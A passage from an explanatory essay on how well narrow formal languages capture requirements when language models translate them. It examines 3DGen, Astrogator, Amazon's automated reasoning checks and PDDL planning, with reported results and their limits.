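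A narrow language cannot express every requirement, and those it cannot express are left out or misrepresented. AWS's *Automated Reasoning checks concepts*, the documentation for a product that turns company policies into logic, gives an example of misrepresentation. If a customer's type must be either "veteran" or "teacher", a customer who is both produces a contradiction.

### Message formats

Internet standards, called RFCs, describe message formats in prose and diagrams, and programmers usually turn these into C by hand. Mistakes are dangerous because an attacker can choose the message. In 2019, developers fixed an out-of-bounds access that had been in Linux's TCP parser for nearly 20 years.

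Fakhoury, Kuppe and colleagues (2024), in *3DGen*, had language models translate RFCs into 3D, a small language for message formats. This 3D description is for a message of two bytes, the first of which must be greater than 42:

```
typedef struct _message {
  UINT8 first { first > 42 };
  UINT8 second;
} message;
```

A tool called EverParse compiles such a description into C code that is proven to be memory-safe and to accept exactly the messages that fit the description. 3DGen works in five steps:

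1. One GPT-4 agent reads the RFC and explains the format to a second agent, which has the 3D manual and writes the description. A third agent runs the tools and reports the results.
2. The 3D compiler checks syntax and types, and any errors go back to the agents.
3. A test generator turns the description into formulas and asks the solver Z3 for packets that the description accepts and packets that it rejects.
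4. Wireshark, a widely used network analyser, labels each packet as valid or invalid. If the description disagrees with a label, the agents revise it.
5. EverParse compiles the final description.

Because 3D is so small, the test generator can also compare two descriptions completely. It uses Z3 to search for a packet of any length that one description accepts and the other rejects. If Z3 proves that there is none in either direction, the two descriptions accept exactly the same packets. Z3 rarely fails to return a result.

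The researchers made five attempts at each of 20 formats. For 9 formats, at least one description agreed with all of Wireshark's labels. For the other 11, they concluded that the descriptions followed the RFC and that Wireshark did not fully enforce it. After two of the researchers corrected the labels by hand, 3DGen had a passing description for all 20. The corrections required some judgement. The RFC for RTP, a protocol for audio and video, gives the protocol's version number as 2, and 3DGen rejected packets with any other version. The researchers relabelled the packets to match, although they acknowledge that the RFC does not state this as a strong constraint.

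This procedure finds errors only where the description and Wireshark disagree. Experts had already written 3D descriptions for seven of the formats, which allowed an independent comparison. Two were equivalent to 3DGen's, and in three cases the difference revealed a mistake by the experts. But 3DGen's descriptions of TCP and IPv4 were too weak, even though they had passed every test. When Fakhoury and colleagues generated new tests from the experts' IPv4 description, 3DGen added the missing constraints. A model newer than GPT-4 would probably need fewer attempts, but it would still need a reliable source of labels.

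Testing which packets a parser accepts also cannot detect a field that the parser reads wrongly. TCP sends the most significant byte of a number first. If a description reverses the byte order, the parser reads a maximum segment size of 1,460 as 46,085. If the field's value has no limits, the right and wrong descriptions accept the same packets, and even the complete comparison would count them as equivalent.

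3D describes one message at a time and cannot express rules for when to send a message or how to answer one. A format description also does not enforce checksums, so the researchers had to switch off Wireshark's checksum tests. For long standards, they gave the agents only the pages about the format, which were 10 of 85 for TCP and 4 of 110 for NTP, a protocol that synchronises clocks. A proven parser is therefore a small part of a correct TCP implementation, though it handles an attacker's data directly.

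### Server configuration

In *Towards Formal Verification of LLM-Generated Code from Natural Language Prompts*, Councilman, Fu and colleagues (2025) worked with Ansible, a language for configuring remote computers. A request to copy a file from one path to another is ambiguous in Ansible because either path could be on the remote machine or on the computer that controls it. The researchers meant a copy within the remote machine, but all six models they tried copied the file from the controlling computer.

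Their system, Astrogator, puts a formal query between the request and the program. For a request to move a file, the query is:

```
move file from remote "/scratch/file.txt" to remote "/home/user/data.txt"
```

The query reads almost like English, but each word has a fixed meaning, so a person who knows no Ansible should be able to confirm it. The query also leaves out technical details the person may not know. For example, it can contain `install numpy`, and a knowledge base supplies the package name, which is `python3-numpy` on Debian. The knowledge base must therefore be trusted too.

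A model writes the Ansible program from the original request. Astrogator then works out what changes the program and the query would each make to a machine, and accepts the program if it makes at least every change the query requires. The query "Create directory /srv/www", for example, doesn't specify the owner, so any program has to determine it. The specification is deliberately weak, and Astrogator lists each accepted program's additional actions and assumptions for the person to judge.

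The six models wrote 1,260 programs for 21 tasks, and 334 of them were correct. Astrogator accepted 277 of the correct programs (83%) and rejected 856 of the 926 incorrect ones (92%). About 20% of the programs it accepted were therefore incorrect.

Of the 70 wrong programs Astrogator accepted, 49 came from one task, copying a file within the remote machine. The programs copied it from the controlling computer instead, and Astrogator accepted them because the result would be right if both computers held the same file. The checker thus allowed an ambiguity that the query was meant to remove. Astrogator listed this assumption, but the experiment counted programs as accepted regardless of the assumptions listed. Without this task, 93% of the accepted programs would have been correct.

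Astrogator wrongly rejected programs mostly because its knowledge base gave only one answer where several were right, such as two valid paths to the same program. It also rejects every program that uses shell commands, and its queries cover mainly files, software packages and user accounts.

The researchers wrote all the queries by hand and did not test whether a model can write them or whether users notice a wrong one. The results therefore measure the checker and provide no evidence about premise 2. Councilman and colleagues expect the approach to work best in narrow domains, which supply both the concepts for the queries and the facts for the knowledge base. They think a similar query language for C or Python would either limit what people could ask for or fill up with low-level detail.

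### Company policies

*A Neurosymbolic Approach to Natural Language Formalization and Verification* (Bayless, Buliani and colleagues, 2025) describes an Amazon system that checks a chatbot's answers against a company's written policy. A language model first translates the policy into variables and logical rules, which experts can review. When the chatbot answers a question, language models translate the exchange into a premise P and a conclusion C, and a solver checks whether C follows from P and the rules.

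A later version of the paper, by An, Bayless and colleagues, gives an example of what the solver adds. Admission to a park costs $37.50 in the low season. Seniors get 40% off but pay a $10 processing fee, and there is a 10% tax. A senior with $35.40 asks whether that is enough, and the chatbot wrongly says no. The usual calculation gives $35.75, but visitors can also buy credits at 60 cents per dollar, which lowers the total to $35.34 even though using them reduces the discount to 25%. Two Claude models from 2025 approved the chatbot's answer, while the solver found the cheaper option.

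To guard against wrong translations, the system has three language models translate each exchange and compares the meanings of the results. Each pair of P and C gets a score:

```
confidence = translations that imply "if P then C" and do not contradict P
             / all translations
```

The second condition matters because a translation that contradicts P would imply "if P then C" vacuously. By default, the system gives a verdict only when all three translations agree, so it does not detect a misreading that all three share.

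Bayless and colleagues report "soundness" above 99%, but the word has a different meaning here from a checker's soundness:

```
soundness = 1 − wrong approvals / all answers checked
```

A system that approved nothing would score 100%. An and colleagues tested their system on 1,689 decisions, using policy translations that no person had reviewed. For comparison, they ran it with a single translation and had three language models judge the answers without formal logic.

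| | Three translations agree | Single translation | Three model judges agree |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct answers approved, of 1,131 | 169 | 317 | 366 |
| Other answers approved, of 558 | 10 | 27 | 30 |
| "Soundness" | 99.4% | 98.4% | 98.2% |
| Share of approvals that were right | 94.4% | 92.2% | 92.4% |

To reach 99.4%, the system withheld approval from 962 correct answers, or 85% of them. Requiring agreement removed 17 of the 27 wrong approvals but also 148 of the 317 correct ones. The model judges approved more than twice as many correct answers, and their approvals were nearly as reliable. On this benchmark, the stronger argument for using logic is that the system can show which rules prove or contradict an answer.

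About a third of the benchmark's answers should not pass, which is probably more than in normal use. If 95% of a chatbot's answers were correct and the system's error rates stayed the same, about 99.4% of the system's approvals would be right. It would still approve only about 14% of all answers.

In An and colleagues' test, AWS's Automated Reasoning checks recognised 14.9% of correct answers. A customer could expect the product to recognise nearly all of them, because AWS's *Automated Reasoning checks is now available in Amazon Bedrock Guardrails* (2025) advertised "up to 99% accuracy at detecting correct responses" and its *Amazon Bedrock Guardrails adds automated reasoning checks in Sydney* (2026) repeated the 99% figure.

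An and colleagues consider this an acceptable tradeoff for regulated industries, because a withheld answer can go to a person or back to the chatbot with the solver's explanation. On policies from six companies, three rounds of revision raised the share of approved answers from 9% to 46%, as judged by the system itself. Several hours of human review also improved the rules for one airline's refund policy, raising the number of correct answers approved from 11 to 20 out of 44 and reducing wrong approvals from two to none. The reviewers had to resolve questions that the policy left open, such as whether a passenger who flew after a five-hour delay could still claim a refund.

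The rules can use only yes/no values, numbers and fixed categories, and AWS warns against policies that depend on free-form text. A verdict of "valid" covers only what the system could translate. According to AWS, the system might approve a student's claim that they can hand in homework late because of a fake doctor's note, if the policy has no variable for whether a note is genuine. The system would probably list the fake note as untranslated, but an application that checks only the verdict would miss this.

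### Plans for the wrong world

Planning systems commonly use PDDL, the Planning Domain Definition Language. A PDDL domain lists the possible actions with their preconditions and effects, and a problem file gives the objects, the starting state and the goal. A sound planner returns only plans that work in that domain. In LLM-Modulo, experts built the domain with a language model's help, but in some newer systems the model writes it alone.

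Laule, Hauswirth and colleagues (2026), in *PDDLCoder*, used a task in which a robot moves coloured rings between pegs. Suppose a model describes picking up a ring like this:

```
(:action pick
  :parameters (?ring ?peg)
  :precondition (and (robot-at ?peg) (on ?ring ?peg) (gripper-empty))
  :effect (and (holding ?ring) (not (on ?ring ?peg)) (not (gripper-empty))))
```

The precondition does not require the ring to be on top. If a blue ring lies on a red one, the planner may pick up the red ring first, which the domain allows but the robot cannot do. Laule and colleagues report that language models often produce plans with this mistake. PDDL could easily express the missing condition, but the task description leaves it out because any person would know it.

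PDDLCoder writes both files and, as it works, can run a syntax checker and a planner or ask a second model whether a plan makes sense. The second model is given the task description and the plan but not the PDDL, so a mistake in the PDDL is less likely to mislead it. Laule and colleagues tested the final plans in simulated environments that gave PDDLCoder no feedback, and the plans worked for 89.6% of 106 problems. Models that planned directly, without PDDL, reached up to 74.5%, and the researchers' adaptations of earlier PDDL methods reached only up to 45.3%. A sound planner with an unreliable domain can evidently do worse than a model planning by itself.

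A plan can work even when the domain is wrong. In the experiments of *Iterative Formalization and Planning in Partially Observable Environments* (2025), some wrong preconditions and effects went unnoticed because the successful runs never exposed them. The problem file can be wrong too. One model's file listed a wine bottle in a cabinet where none had been seen, and the planner's plan then failed in the simulator.

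Oswald, Obolensky and colleagues (2026), in *Model Space Reasoning as Search in Feedback Space for Planning Domain Generation*, compare a generated domain with a correct one by exchanging plans:

```
score = ½ · (share of the correct domain's plans that work in the generated one)
      + ½ · (share of the generated domain's plans that work in the correct one)
```

For the rings, the first share is 1, because removing a precondition never invalidates a plan. The second share is below 1 whenever a generated plan moves a covered ring, which shows that the domain is too weak. A domain that is too strict lowers the first share. *SPAR* (2025) uses the same two-way test for drone planning. Oswald and colleagues consider writing domains from text an open problem, although gpt-5-mini got each of their test domains right at least once with feedback and repeated search. Part of that feedback came from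 the correct domain's plans, which a person with a new task would not normally have.

Translation is easier when experts have already written the domain and the model has to add only the goal. *Which LLM is Best for Translating Natural Language Goals to PDDL* (Balyo, Chrpa and Youngblood, 2026) tested this with goals written by video-game testers. All six models translated more than 92% of the goals correctly, and the best, Gemini 2.5 Flash, reached 96%. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (Dantas, Nowroozi and colleagues, 2026) cites a benchmark on which only 25% to 34% of translations into PDDL had the right meaning. The tasks and scoring methods differ too much for these figures to show a trend.

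### How much each language left out

None of these studies measured what share of a requirement was lost, but they show what kinds of things were missing and how a person could find out.

| System | What its language can express | What it left out | How a person can find out |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3DGen | The layout and permitted values of one message | Checksums and the rest of the protocol | From the definition of the language |
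| Astrogator | Changes to files, packages and users | Shell commands and details the query leaves open | From the list of additional actions and assumptions |
| Amazon's checks | Rules about numbers, categories and yes/no values | Free text and anything without a variable | From the list of untranslated parts, if the models notice them |
| PDDLCoder | Actions with certain effects in a fully known world | Chance, hidden facts and conditions the model forgot | By reviewing the domain or seeing a plan fail |

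3DGen left out most of the TCP standard, but this is unlikely to mislead anyone, because nobody expects a format description to manage a connection. An omission does more harm when the result appears to account for what was left out. For example, the verdict on the homework seems to take the doctor's note into account, and the robot's plan seems to allow for rings that lie on top of each other, even though both were omitted.

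The two omissions also need different remedies. PDDL can already express that a ring must be on top, so a better translation would be enough. The homework policy needs a new variable. But each new variable gives the models' translations another way to differ, and An and colleagues found that variables with overlapping meanings led to inconsistent translations, which the system withholds. Their translation of a 274-page document had 1,968 variables. AWS recommends a separate policy for each subject, such as employee benefits or loan eligibility. This keeps the number of variables down, but an answer that depends on two subjects may not be fully covered by either policy.
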